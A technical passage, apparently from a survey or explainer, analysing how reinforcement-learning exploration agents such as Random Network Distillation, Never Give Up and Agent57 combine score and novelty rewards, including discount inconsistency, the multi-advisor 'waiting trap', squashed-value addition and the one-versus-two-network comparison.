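With one discount factor, the value of a state equals the expected reward on the next step plus γ times the value of the state that follows. This relation is called the Bellman equation, and temporal-difference learning relies on it. Each of Random Network Distillation's heads satisfies a Bellman equation of its own, but their sum does not satisfy one with any single discount factor. With equal weights, and leaving out the averaging over chance, the sum is:

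V(s) = e + i + 0.999 · V_E(s′) + 0.99 · V_I(s′)

Suppose the next state has a total value of 10. That adds 9.99 to the current state's value if it all comes from expected score, but 9.90 if it all comes from expected novelty, so the total alone isn't enough to calculate the current state's value. Factoring 0.99 out of the equation leaves an extra term, 0.009 · V_E(s′), which a critic can't calculate without a separate extrinsic estimate. Romoff and colleagues derive a similar extra term for a single reward with two discount factors.

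The agent's ranking of two options can also change over time. Another invented case uses the same discount factors and equal weights. A corridor has a door 100 steps from the start, which leads to an unseen room with a bonus of 1. A player who enters can't come back, and one who walks past reaches a score of 0.5 after another 100 steps.

| Where the agent is | Bonus of 1 behind the door | Score of 0.5 at the end |
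|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.366 | 0.5 × 0.999²⁰⁰ = 0.409 |
| At the door | 1 | 0.5 × 0.999¹⁰⁰ = 0.452 |

Walking past the door is better when judged from the start, but going in is much better when judged from the door. The ranking flips after 13 steps because the bonus gains about 1% in value with every step towards it and the score only about 0.1%. With a single discount factor, both would grow at the same rate and the ranking would never change.

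Training compares the two options at the door, where the combined advantage favors going in, so the trained agent goes in. Accurate heads at the start therefore give an extrinsic value of 0 and an intrinsic value of 0.366. Neither estimate includes the 0.409 from the plan to stay out, because both heads evaluate the agent's actual behavior and so already account for the reversal at the door. If a switch at the start could lock the door without penalty, pressing it would raise the combined value from 0.366 to 0.409, and training would favor pressing it.

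Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, proves that this is a general problem. Suppose a combination of objectives with different discount factors must follow the standard axioms of rational choice, rank two options equally whenever they are equal under every objective, and rank tomorrow's actions the same way today and tomorrow. No fixed combination meets all these conditions for every possible set of objectives. If the discount factors are equal, a weighted sum does. Economists have found the same difficulty in groups of people. Jackson and Yariv's *Collective Time Preferences* shows that people who discount the future differently can combine their preferences consistently and respect unanimous ones only by letting one person decide.

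Pitis solves this by multiplying each weight by its own discount factor at every step, so that the weights depend on the past. In the corridor, the weight on the bonus would have fallen to 0.366 and the weight on the score to 0.905 by the time the agent reached the door. The bonus would then count for 0.366 and the score for 0.905 × 0.452 = 0.409, the same values as at the start, so the agent would walk past. The agent's state needs only one extra number per reward. The drawback is that the priorities at the start then govern everything that follows, so Pitis also proposes letting old weights gradually fade. Random Network Distillation keeps its weights fixed.

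The corridor also shows why the current screen may not be enough to act on. To get the best combined return from where they started, a player who starts at the door should go in, while one who started 100 steps earlier should walk past. *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria* proves that, for sums of returns with different discount factors, there may be no policy based only on the current state that comes close to the best result. Policies that also depend on time do achieve the best result. Feinberg and Shwartz, in *Mixed Criteria*, show that adding the time step to the state turns the problem into an ordinary one with a single discount factor.

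### Discounting in the critic and the actor

Even with one reward, most actor-critic agents discount inconsistently. The critic discounts future rewards, but the actor's update omits the factor γᵗ that the theory requires at step t. *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2019) proves that the resulting update need not be the gradient of any objective, and constructs a case in which it leads to the worst possible policy. Practitioners omit the factor because it would give later steps almost no weight. *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Zhang, Laroche and colleagues, 2022) attributes any performance gain from omitting it to the network learning better features from those later steps.

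With two discount factors, the omission can matter even in a simple task. Pitis describes an agent that chooses each day between play, which gives a reward of 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work, which gives 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Always playing is worth 1.00 and always working is worth 3.00. Playing once and then working forever is worth 3.20, so an agent that replans each day always chooses to play today and start work tomorrow. It therefore plays every day and ends up with 1.00.

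An agent trained on the sum of the advantages from two accurate value heads would reach the same result without planning. Today's choice doesn't affect what is possible tomorrow, so each head gives the same estimate for the next day after either action. The actions differ only in their immediate rewards, 0.5 for play and 0.3 for work, so the combined advantage always favors play, and training continues until the agent never works. Including the missing factor for each reward, 0.5ᵗ for play and 0.9ᵗ for work, would reverse the result. Over all future days, the pull towards play would add up to 0.5 × 2 = 1 and the pull towards work to 0.3 × 10 = 3.

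Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) prove in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch* that, with one discount factor, the usual update still reaches the best policy if the agent stores separate action probabilities for every state. The work-and-play agent has only one state, so it could store its probabilities this way, and the proof would cover it if both rewards had the same discount factor. Always playing would then be the best policy, since 0.5 is more than 0.3 every day.

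## Separate action values and the policy they assume

The two value heads in Random Network Distillation evaluate the same policy because they learn from the same batch of that policy's own play. Q-learning doesn't guarantee this. Its estimates assume that the agent takes the best action next, so an agent with separate extrinsic and intrinsic action values needs a rule for which action is best. The simplest option is to run ordinary Q-learning separately for each reward. Each set of values then assumes that the agent next takes the action with the highest value in that set. When those actions differ, at least one assumption is false, because the agent can take only one action at a time.

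### An agent that waits forever

Suppose a game has one state and three actions. Going left gives an extrinsic reward of 1 and ends the game. Going right gives an intrinsic reward of 1 and ends the game. Waiting gives no reward and leads back to the same state. The discount factor is 0.9, the rewards have equal weights, and neither return continues past game over. The agent does best by taking either reward at once, for a combined return of 1.

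If each set of values is computed using its own best next action, the extrinsic value of waiting is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, since the agent could go left on the next step. The intrinsic value of waiting is also 0.9, since the agent could go right.

| Action | Extrinsic value | Intrinsic value | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Right | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Wait | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |

After waiting, the agent faces the same values again, so it waits forever and collects nothing. Each column is correct by itself, because 0.9 is the best extrinsic return available after waiting, and likewise for the intrinsic return. But no single agent can collect both. More training doesn't help, because each column already satisfies its own Q-learning equations exactly.

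The problem disappears if both sets of values assume that the next action is the one with the highest *sum*. In the table above, that action is waiting, so its extrinsic and intrinsic values each become 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and their sum falls to 1.62. The sum is 1.46 after the next update and 0.96 after six updates in total, which is below the 1 for going left or right. If the agent breaks the tie by going left, the extrinsic value of waiting settles at 0.9 and the intrinsic value at 0. Their sum is 0.9, the correct value of collecting a reward of 1 one step late.

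### Learning from the action the agent takes

Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describe an agent made of subagents, each with its own reward function and action values. A central arbitrator adds up the values and picks the action with the highest total. If every subagent learns by Sarsa, the agent reaches a globally optimal policy, whereas local Q-learning leads to suboptimal behavior. Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the difference to the fact that the subagents do not control the agent. Sarsa updates every subagent's values using the action the agent actually takes next, while Q-learning updates each subagent's values as if the agent would always take that subagent's best action next.

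Sarsa's values also account for the agent's exploratory moves. Suppose the player in the waiting game goes left, except that 10% of the time it picks one of the three actions at random. The accurate Sarsa values of waiting are then about 0.87 extrinsic and 0.03 intrinsic, for a total of 0.90. The intrinsic part comes entirely from occasional random moves to the right. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues split rewards to explain an agent's choices in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, and they object to Sarsa for this reason. Agents usually stop making random moves after training, so the learned values describe a policy that is no longer in use. Reducing the random moves during training doesn't fully solve this, because the agent still needs experience of the actions it normally rejects.

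Plain Sarsa is also unsuitable for Agent57 because the agent learns from stored sequences recorded by 256 copies of itself, each with its own rate of random moves and a slightly outdated network. The next action in a recording may therefore differ from the one the current agent would take. Using the action with the highest sum avoids this mismatch, and *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) mentions an earlier design with a Sarsa-like update of that kind.

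Adding values also requires the rewards to have comparable scales. Simpkins and Isbell trained a simulated rabbit with one module for finding food and another for avoiding a wolf. When they multiplied the wolf module's rewards by ten, the agent that summed Sarsa values converged to a lower score. In an exploration agent, the mixture weight β has to correct for any difference in scale between points and novelty rewards.

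### When the trap occurs

Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, analyze the waiting trap in general. Their *advisors* are learners that each send action values to an aggregator, which takes the action with the highest weighted sum. They call a state an *attractor* if the following inequality holds there:

max over actions of Σ wⱼQⱼ < γ · Σ wⱼ (max over actions of Qⱼ)

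Here Qⱼ is advisor j's value estimate, based on that advisor's own best actions, and wⱼ is its weight. The left side is the highest value that any single action offers. The right side is the value that waiting one step appears to offer, since it adds up the values of every advisor's best action as if the agent could take them all. In the waiting game, the left side is 1 and the right side is 1.8.

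If two rewards r₁ and r₂ each end the game, the agent waits when γ is greater than both r₁/(r₁ + r₂) and r₂/(r₁ + r₂). For equal rewards, any discount factor above 0.5 is enough. If the rewards are equal but the novelty bonus is weighted by β < 1, the agent waits when γ > 1/(1 + β). Agent57's largest β is 0.3, which gives a threshold of 0.77, and its discount factors are all 0.99 or higher. At γ = 0.99, a β just over 0.01 would be enough to make the agent wait.

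A fading bonus can eventually get the agent to stop waiting, but only if the agent visits the novel place, because the bonus on the right does not shrink while the agent waits. Occasional random moves would take the agent there, and once the bonus fell below about 0.11, going left would be worth more than waiting. At γ = 0.99, the bonus would have to fall to about 0.01.

An attractor can occur without a "wait" action. Laroche and colleagues give an example from Pac-Boy, a simplified Ms. Pac-Man in which the player collects fruit in a maze. The player stands beside a wall with three fruits two steps away in different directions. A step towards one fruit is a step away from the other two, so it appears to be worth γ + 2γ³. Walking into the wall keeps all three at the same distance and appears to be worth 3γ². At γ = 0.9, these values are 2.36 and 2.43, so the player walks into the wall indefinitely.

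In an earlier version of the paper, Laroche and colleagues also describe a player that must move at every step, in a two-by-two square surrounded by eight fruits. For any γ above 0.5, the player keeps moving inside the square and never eats. Adding random moves doesn't always solve this, because an agent can wander through a large set of similar states without reaching a goal.

Attractors can't occur if, for every advisor, no action is worse than losing a turn, as in scheduling problems where each advisor tracks the progress of one job. They also can't occur in a deterministic task without negative rewards, where the agent can undo every move, if the discount factor is at most 1/(n − 1) for n actions. With four directions of movement the limit is 1/3, at which a reward five steps away keeps less than half a percent of its value, so the agent could hardly learn a long route to an unexplored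 room.

Laroche and colleagues tested this in an 11-by-11 maze with 75 possible fruit positions and two randomly moving ghosts. The reward was 1 for eating a fruit and −10 for touching a ghost. When each advisor assumed its own best actions and γ was 0.9, the player went to the middle of the maze and stayed there until a ghost came close. It scored barely better than a simple linear Q-learning baseline. With γ = 0.4 it played almost optimally, because going to the nearest fruit is a good strategy in this maze. Advisors that assumed the aggregator's choice were also close to optimal, even with γ = 0.9.

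The researchers then added random noise to the rewards. The agent with γ = 0.4 could no longer detect distant fruit reliably, while the agent with the shared policy and γ = 0.9 did better even when its noise had 100 times the variance.

Laroche and colleagues prove that the shared policy leads to the global optimum if every advisor has access to the full state. As the earlier version of their paper explains, if every advisor updates towards the value of the aggregator's best action, the weighted sum of their values changes exactly as it would under ordinary Q-learning on the total reward. In Pac-Boy, each advisor saw only its own fruit or ghost and could not predict the aggregator's next action, so the proof did not apply, though training converged anyway. Agent57 avoids this problem because its two networks receive the same inputs. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement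 Learning* (2023) applies the same principle to subtasks with a strict order of priority, using an update that reflects the combined agent's policy instead of each subtask's own.

### Why one system accepted the error

van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning*, present a system whose basic version does let each head assume its own best actions. They acknowledge that the sum of the separately optimal values differs from the true optimal value and that acting on it is generally not optimal. Their defense is that an agent only needs its values to rank actions well. Very different value functions can produce the same policy, and some are much easier to learn than others. In a maze with many objects, the true optimal value depends on every object at once, while the value of reaching one particular fruit depends only on the player's position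 and that fruit. They accept a somewhat worse policy in exchange for faster learning.

Their experiments support splitting the reward more than they support letting each head follow its own best action. In one task, an agent had to collect five fruits placed at random among ten possible locations on a 10-by-10 grid. The system had one head per location and clearly outperformed DQN with the same network, but the best version trained every head on the value of a policy that moves at random.

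These random-policy values add up correctly because all the heads evaluate the same fixed policy. In the waiting game, the random-policy value of waiting is about 0.43 for each reward, or 0.86 in total, so an agent acting on the sums would leave at once. However, the values overstate danger. Laroche and colleagues found that advisors that assumed a random policy kept the player away from fruit near ghosts, since a random walk there often ends badly.

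The Ms. Pac-Man agent of van Seijen and colleagues also used random-policy values. It combined nearly 1,800 small value functions, each for reaching one position on a map, and scored 25,304 points from the standard start, compared with 15,693 for a human player. An exploration head added a bonus to actions the agent had seldom tried in the current state. That head gave only the immediate bonus, so its values didn't depend on the agent's future policy.

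Juozapaitis and colleagues found that an agent can get stuck when each head follows its own best actions. They trained three kinds of agent on a small grid with cliffs, a monster, gold bars and treasure, where reaching a treasure ended the game. The agent using the Hybrid Reward Architecture's update reached the cell directly below a treasure, then repeatedly walked into the wall beside it until time ran out. Its gold component predicted that the agent could still fetch the gold after bumping into the wall, and its treasure component predicted that it could still take the treasure. Moving up to the treasure would have ended the game without the gold, so that action had a lower total predicted value. Agents trained with Sarsa or with the shared best action learned the optimal policy.

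### Agent57's proof

Badia and colleagues use the shared best action in Agent57 and prove in an appendix that combining the two sets of values solves the original problem, which has one mixed reward. The proof uses *value iteration*, an idealized form of Q-learning that updates every action in every state at once, with full knowledge of how the game works.

Let e and i be the extrinsic and intrinsic rewards, and let Q_E and Q_I be the current estimates for every state and action. Each round begins by finding the policy π that takes the action with the highest Q_E + βQ_I in every state. For any set of values Q, let P·Q be the average value of the next state and action if the agent follows π from the next step on. The round then updates both sets of values with the same π:

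new Q_E = e + γP·Q_E

new Q_I = i + γP·Q_I

The proof tracks the weighted sum Q = Q_E + βQ_I through one round:

1. new Q = new Q_E + β · new Q_I
2. new Q = (e + γP·Q_E) + β(i + γP·Q_I)
3. new Q = (e + βi) + γP·(Q_E + βQ_I)
4. new Q = (e + βi) + γP·Q

Line 1 defines the weighted sum after the update, and line 2 substitutes the two update rules. Line 3 collects the rewards in one bracket and the future values in the other. This step works because P takes an average, which is also why the values of a fixed policy add up. It also requires the same γ and the same P in both updates. Line 4 replaces the last bracket with Q, by definition.

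The result is an ordinary update for a single reward, e + βi. Since π takes the action with the highest Q in every state, the update is also a round of value iteration for that reward. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so Q converges to the optimal values for the mixed reward from any starting estimates.

If each set of values were based on its own best actions, the proof would fail at line 3, because the extrinsic and intrinsic averages would be taken over different policies and there would be no common P to factor out. In the waiting game, the extrinsic values would be computed for a player that goes left after waiting, and the intrinsic values for one that goes right.

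The proof covers the sum of the components, but not whether each one converges to a meaningful value. For Q-learning with separate tables of values, Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that each component converges to the expected return of its own reward under the optimal policy, given the usual conditions for Q-learning to converge. This is harder to prove because a component's updates may not bring it steadily closer to the correct value while the shared policy is still changing. They do so only after a finite number of updates.

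Component values can depend on how the agent breaks ties. In the waiting game, going left and going right are equally good, so there is more than one optimal policy. Waiting has an extrinsic value of 0.9 and an intrinsic value of 0 if the agent breaks the tie by going left, and the reverse if it goes right. The sum is the same under both policies, but the extrinsic values differ greatly.

### What the proof assumes

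The first assumption is that both rewards share a discount factor. Agent57 trains 32 policies, each with its own pair of β and γ, and the proof applies to each policy separately as long as its two components share that γ. The paper's list of settings is confusing because it also gives a discount of 0.99 for the intrinsic reward and 0.997 for the extrinsic one. These entries may be left over from Never Give Up, whose settings Badia and colleagues largely reuse. If the components used different discount factors, as in Random Network Distillation, line 3 would not hold.

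The other main assumption is that updates are exact, but Agent57 learns from samples of recorded play and stores its values in neural networks. Its training method, Retrace, uses rewards from several recorded steps and gives later steps less weight when the recorded actions are unlikely under the policy it is evaluating. Badia and colleagues extend the proof to Retrace. Both components use the same sequences and the same target policy, so the recorded steps have the same weights in both calculations and the two results still add up to the combined one.

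The proof doesn't cover the errors of the neural networks. Badia and colleagues describe the split as equivalent to a single network "under a simple gradient descent optimizer", but they train Agent57 with the more complex Adam optimizer.

### Adding squashed values

Agent57 also departs from the proof in a way that would matter even with perfect networks. Returns in Atari games range from a few points to hundreds of thousands, which makes them hard for a network to represent. Agent57's networks therefore learn *squashed* values. Apart from a small additional term of 0.001z, the squashing function for positive values is:

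h(z) = √(z + 1) − 1

Squashing turns a return of 24 into 4 and a return of 99 into 9. During training, the program unsquashes the estimated future value, discounts it, adds the reward, and squashes the result again.

Badia and colleagues prove that the split still works if the program undoes the squashing before adding the two components. It then ranks actions by h(h⁻¹(Q_E) + βh⁻¹(Q_I)), where h⁻¹ is the inverse of h. The proof has the same steps as before because the unsquashed values add in the ordinary way. In their main experiments, however, they add the squashed values directly and rank actions by Q_E + βQ_I.

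With β = 1, the two rules can disagree:

| | Extrinsic return | Intrinsic return | Actual mixture | Squashed values | Sum of squashed values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First action | 48 | 24 | 72 | 6 and 4 | 10 |
| Second action | 99 | 0 | 99 | 9 and 0 | 9 |

The second action has the higher mixture, but an agent that adds squashed values takes the first. Including the 0.001z term changes the sums only slightly, to 10.07 and 9.10. Undoing the squashing before adding would give the first action h(72), or about 7.5, and the second action 9, which ranks them correctly.

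Square roots grow more slowly as numbers get larger, so adding the squashed values directly favors actions that offer some of each reward over actions that offer a lot of one. This can also change which action ranks higher at Agent57's largest weight, 0.3. An action with returns of 48 extrinsic and 143 intrinsic has a mixture of 90.9, which is less than the 99 of an action with returns of 99 extrinsic and 0 intrinsic. But the first action's squashed values add up to 6 + 0.3 × 11 = 9.3, which is more than the second's 9.

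Direct addition also means that β no longer sets a fixed trade-off between score and novelty. With β = 0.3, an intrinsic return of 3 should be worth an extrinsic return of 0.9. After squashing, it adds 0.3 to the sum. To match that, an agent that otherwise expects no score would need an extrinsic return of about 0.7, while an agent that already expects 99 would need about 6 more. The same expected intrinsic return therefore influences the agent's choices more when it expects a high score.

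This error differs from the waiting trap because both components still assume the same future policy, so each is still a correct squashed forecast for that policy. In the waiting game, the squashed values sum to 0.41 for going left and 0.38 for waiting and then going left, so the agent doesn't wait.

Badia and colleagues compared the two ways of adding the values on ten difficult Atari games and found no apparent difference in performance. They point out that the two rules choose the same action when β is zero or very large, because only one component then matters and squashing doesn't change the order of its values. This may partly explain the result, since Agent57's reported scores come from whichever policy in the family has recently scored best, and the two rules are identical for the policy with β = 0. Similar scores are therefore weak evidence that policies with intermediate β behave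 alike under both rules.

Badia and colleagues conjecture that, for those intermediate weights, direct addition produces values that are optimal for some non-linear combination of the two rewards. This can't be true in general if the combination is a fixed formula applied to the rewards at each step. Suppose all rewards arrive one unit at a time, on separate steps, and discounting is negligible. Let a and b be the positive values the formula gives to a unit of score and a unit of novelty. With β = 1, the agent prefers 48 units of score and 24 of novelty to 99 units of score, so 24b must be greater than 51a. By symmetry, it also prefers 24 units of score and 48 of novelty to 99 units of novelty, so 24a must be greater than 51b. These conditions contradict each other, since each unit would have to be worth more than twice as much as the other.

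## One network or two in Never Give Up and Agent57

Agent57's proof holds only under ideal conditions, and in practice its two networks can perform very differently from Never Give Up's single network. On the Atari game *Surround*, the single network scored about the same as random play, while two networks came close to a perfect score.

### A bonus that returns in every game

The Never Give Up bonus multiplies two measures of novelty. One compares the current screen with earlier screens from the same episode, and the other compares it with everything the agent has seen during training.

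For the within-game measure, the agent keeps a memory that starts empty in every game. A small network turns each screen into a list of numbers, which the program stores. Badia and colleagues train this network to look at two consecutive screens and guess which action the agent took between them. Things the agent cannot influence, such as pedestrians in a busy street, don't help with the guess, so the network has little reason to represent them. The program then finds the ten stored entries closest to the new one and gives each a similarity between 0 and 1. The within-game bonus is:

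r = 1 / (√(sum of the similarities) + 0.001)

If all ten entries match the new one exactly, the bonus is about 0.3. If all ten are at the typical distance for tenth-nearest neighbors, each similarity is about 0.001 and the bonus is about 10.

The lifetime measure is a scaling factor based on Random Network Distillation's prediction error. The factor is 1 plus the number of standard deviations by which the error exceeds its running average, limited to between 1 and 5. An error two standard deviations above average therefore triples the within-game bonus.

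Since the factor never drops below 1, familiarity from earlier games can't reduce the bonus below its within-game value. The agent still gets a bonus for entering a room in a new game, even if it has entered that room in thousands of games before. In Random Network Distillation, the bonus for such a room would have fallen almost to zero.

The researchers tested the within-game measure in a maze of 21 by 21 cells whose walls changed color at random on every step. There was no score, and walking into a wall ended the episode. The agent learned to follow each branch as far as it could before turning back. A Random Network Distillation agent and an agent whose screen-converting network had random, untrained weights learned only to avoid the walls, because moving back and forth between two cells kept producing new screens.

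### One network for 32 policies

A bonus that never fades keeps influencing any policy trained on it. Badia and colleagues point out that the exploratory behavior "cannot be easily turned off" because the value function encodes it directly. Never Give Up has no separate value heads, so there is no separate novelty term to remove.

Never Give Up trains a family of 32 policies in one network, each with its own weight β on the intrinsic reward, from 0 to 0.3. The network takes a marker for the weight as an input and estimates action values for that weight. The policy for β = 0 has no incentive to explore. Each weight also has its own discount factor, from 0.997 for β = 0 to 0.99 for β = 0.3. The network has a memory of earlier steps and receives the previous action and the previous extrinsic and intrinsic rewards, because the intrinsic reward depends on parts of the game that the current screen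 doesn't show.

The researchers chose 32 policies, although two, one exploring and one playing for points, would have been enough in principle. These two extremes can behave very differently, and small steps between them make training more efficient. Before the agent has scored any points, the exploratory policies also give the shared layers something to learn from, which helps the score-only policy.

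Subtracting the estimate for β = 0 from the estimate for a larger β does not recover the novelty part, because the two estimates describe different policies. In the invented game, a coin on the left is worth 1 and an unseen room on the right is worth 2. The best value is 1 with β = 0 and 2 with β = 1, so the difference is 1. But the agent with β = 1 goes right, where it expects no score and a bonus of 2.

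Never Give Up was the first agent to average a positive score on *Pitfall!* without demonstrations or hand-crafted features, with 8,400 points. Training a family of policies also improved results on some easier games. On *Pong*, a version with a single policy at β = 0.3 averaged −9.4, while the full family's policy trained only on score (β = 0) averaged 19.6 out of a possible 21. The effect of β varied between games. On *Q\*bert*, the policies for β = 0 and β = 0.3 scored about the same, but on *Montezuma's Revenge*, the exploratory policy scored higher than the score-only one. Badia and colleagues attribute this to the long sequences of unrewarding moves needed to get past the first level, which the score-only policy failed to learn.

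The single network also had drawbacks. On *Breakout*, the full family of 32 policies averaged 533 points, while R2D2, the DeepMind agent that Never Give Up builds on, averaged 838 without a novelty bonus. Badia and colleagues suggest that what the network learns from the bonus interferes slightly with the score-only policy. But the version with one exploratory policy scored 864, so the problem evidently came from learning all 32 policies together rather than from the bonus itself. The researchers expected separate representations to help, and they name *Surround* and *Ice Hockey* as games where the best exploring and scoring policies may be too different for one network.

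### Agent57's second network

Agent57 replaces the single network with two networks of the same design, one for the score and one for the bonus. Both still take the policy marker as input, so the extrinsic network gives 32 score forecasts for each action, one per policy. The forecast for β = 0.3 estimates how many points the agent will collect if it pursues that mixture of score and bonus.

Each network is trained on its own loss, which Badia and colleagues argue lets it adapt to the size and variability of its own reward. Each network also has its own optimizer state. Their optimizer, Adam, divides each weight update by a running average of recent gradient sizes. In a shared network, large, noisy errors from the bonus would raise that average and shrink the updates driven by the score.

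Agent57 also widens the range of discount factors. Its 32 pairs run from β = 0 with a discount factor of 0.9999 to β = 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.99. This gives the score-only policy a horizon of about 10,000 steps, or 11 minutes of play, and the most exploratory policy a horizon of about 100 steps. The short horizon is enough for exploration because the bonus arrives at almost every step, while points can be far apart.

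### How task score selects the policy

Never Give Up plays each of its policies equally often. At the start of each game, Agent57 picks a pair of β and γ using a *bandit*, a method for choosing repeatedly among options whose payoffs are unknown. The payoff is the undiscounted game score without the bonus, so it is comparable across pairs.

Each of the 256 parallel copies of the agent has its own bandit, because each copy makes a different share of random moves. Half the time, the bandit picks a pair at random. Otherwise it picks the pair with the highest value of:

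average score over recent games + √(1 / number of recent games with this pair)

"Recent" means the last 160 games according to the main text, but the list of settings gives 90. The second term favors pairs that the copy has seldom tried. It never exceeds 1, so if the bandit uses raw points, as the formula implies, the term matters only in games with very low scores. In other games, the copy tries other pairs almost entirely through the half of its choices that are random.

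Suppose the score-only policy has recently averaged 400 points and the policy with β = 0.3 has averaged 2,500, because it wanders into rooms with treasure. The bandit then favors β = 0.3, but that policy will still pass up points for enough novelty, because it was trained to. The bandit uses task score to choose a policy, but it doesn't change how that policy weighs score against novelty. Its choices also influence which policies improve fastest, because Agent57 uses each recorded game to train only the policy that played it.

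The bandit's choice of β and γ varied between games and over time. On *Skiing*, where the whole reward comes at the end of the run, it soon settled on a high discount factor. On *Gravitar* and *Beam Rider*, it began with exploratory policies and moved towards score-seeking ones. On *H.E.R.O.*, it generally chose a high β and a low γ throughout training. The published scores come from a separate copy of the agent with its own bandit, so a published score can come from a policy that is still partly pursuing novelty.

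### The random coin experiment

Badia and colleagues used a simple task to isolate the effect of the second network. An agent and a coin start at random positions in an empty room of 15 by 15 cells, and the agent can move up, down, left or right. Stepping on the coin gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, which otherwise ends after 200 steps. The researchers trained Never Give Up for 150 million frames with one network and with two, using different values of the largest β, and measured how often the score-only policy and the most exploratory policy collected the coin.

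The best score-only policy walks straight to the coin, while the best exploratory policy avoids it because taking it ends the episode and stops further bonuses. The room has 225 cells, so the agent can enter a new one on each of the 200 steps. If each new cell earned a bonus of 1, the bonuses' discounted total would be about 87 at γ = 0.99. Avoiding the coin would then beat taking it at once for any β above about 0.012.

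With one network, the score-only policy failed to reach the coin more often as the largest β grew, even though its objective gave the bonus no weight. Using two networks let it reach the coin over a much wider range of weights.

Badia and colleagues attribute the failure to the range of values the single network has to represent. In the example with β = 0.3, the exploratory policy's return is about 26, which the squashing function turns into 4.2. The score-only policy's return is at most 1, or 0.41 after squashing. To find the coin quickly, the network also has to distinguish good moves from bad ones. If the coin is ten steps away and γ is 0.997, a step towards it and a step away differ by only about 0.002 in squashed value. The same weights therefore have to produce values around 4 for one policy and represent differences of 0.002 accurately for another. In the two-network version, the extrinsic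 network never has to output more than 0.41 for any policy, because it is not trained on the bonus.

The researchers point out that the problem depends on the coin ending the episode. If the game continued, the exploratory policy could pick up the coin early and go on exploring, so both policies could start the same way. A large bonus therefore causes the failure only if the best policies for different weights also conflict.

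### Surround and the ten-game comparison

In *Surround*, each of two players steers a snake that leaves a trail, and scores by trapping the other. Scores range from −10 to 10. Never Give Up scored −9.3, and random play scores −10. With two networks and no other change, the score rose to 9.8.

The paper gives two explanations for this failure. In the main text, Badia and colleagues compare the game to the random coin task. Winning a point sends the player back to the starting position, while wandering without trapping the opponent leads to new screens. In the appendix, they conjecture that the exploratory policy instead loses points on purpose, because restarting makes the screens more varied. The explanations disagree on whether restarting increases or reduces novelty, and no experiment shows which is right. The appendix also reports that Agent57's exploratory policy beats the human average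 on *Surround*. If so, exploring and scoring conflict less in this game than in the random coin task, and the comparison explains only part of the failure.

*Ice Hockey* fits the pattern better. The exploratory policy moves around the rink looking for new configurations and doesn't try to score goals. Never Give Up averaged −3 and Agent57 averaged 64.

The researchers ran broader comparisons on ten games that they call the challenging set, chosen for hard exploration or long delays before reward. The set is still in use. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) uses it to test Wayfarer, an agent that learns from a single copy of the game for 200 million frames. Badia and colleagues measured performance by a capped score, in which random play counts as 0%, the human average as 100%, and anything higher still as 100%. Removing the second network from Agent57 cut the average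 capped score by more than 20%. These are the four games on which the one-network version fell below the human average, along with *Montezuma's Revenge*:

| Game | One network, with bandit | Agent57 | Average human | Capped score with one network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surround | −7.6 | 9.5 | 6.5 | 15% |
| Pitfall! | 2,980 | 18,756 | 6,464 | 48% |
| Private Eye | 43,823 | 79,716 | 69,571 | 63% |
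| Freeway | 26.4 | 32.6 | 29.6 | 89% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 7,620 | 9,352 | 4,753 | 100% |

The drop calculated from these averages is slightly smaller, about 18.5 points, perhaps because the researchers capped each run separately. *Surround* alone accounts for almost half of the drop. Scores on *Pitfall!* and *Private Eye* varied widely between runs, so the evidence from those games is weaker.

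Badia and colleagues also state that the second network made no game in the set worse. Their tables suggest two exceptions when neither version has the bandit. On *Private Eye*, one network averaged 100,314 points and two averaged 63,953. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, one network averaged 19,094 and two averaged 11,540. With three runs per setting and large differences between runs, these gaps could be due to chance, but the results don't show that the split helps on every game.

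In 2020 Agent57 became the first agent to beat the human average on all 57 games of the standard Atari benchmark. Never Give Up and DeepMind's planning agent MuZero had each done so on 51 games, and R2D2 on 52. Agent57 passed the human average on 51 games within 5 billion frames, but needed 78 billion, or about 41 years of continuous play, for the last one, *Skiing*. It narrowly beat the human average on *Skiing*, scoring −4,203 against −4,337, and each published score is the highest average reached during training. MuZero was stronger on typical games, with a median score 24 times the human average, compared with 19 times for Agent57. The 57-game result also depended on the bandit and on training with longer sequences of play, so it doesn't measure the effect of the second network alone.

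### Why the split helped Agent57 and not Random Network Distillation

Burda and colleagues had found that a second head did not help when both returns were episodic. No experiment directly compares their result with Agent57's, so any explanation for the difference is an inference, but the two papers suggest several.

The most likely cause is the number of policies. The Random Network Distillation agent has one policy and one fixed pair of weights, so even a single head only has to predict returns of roughly one size. Never Give Up's network has to predict returns for 32 policies, and in the random coin task the problem got worse as those returns differed more in size.

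The effect of a critic's error also depends on how the agent uses the critic. In Random Network Distillation, a small error slightly changes an advantage that also reflects dozens of steps of real rewards. In Never Give Up, the agent ranks actions by the critic's estimates, so an error of 0.002 can make it choose the wrong action.

Burda and colleagues compared one output with two, while Badia and colleagues compared one network with two complete networks that had separate optimizer states. When two outputs share layers, both errors still affect most of the weights.

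Finally, Burda and colleagues ran their test only on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where picking up keys helps with both exploring and scoring. Agent57's results on that game are compatible with theirs, since its averages of 7,620 with one network and 9,352 with two differ by less than the variation between runs. The large gains from using two networks came on other games, above all *Surround*.

### MEME shares the layers again

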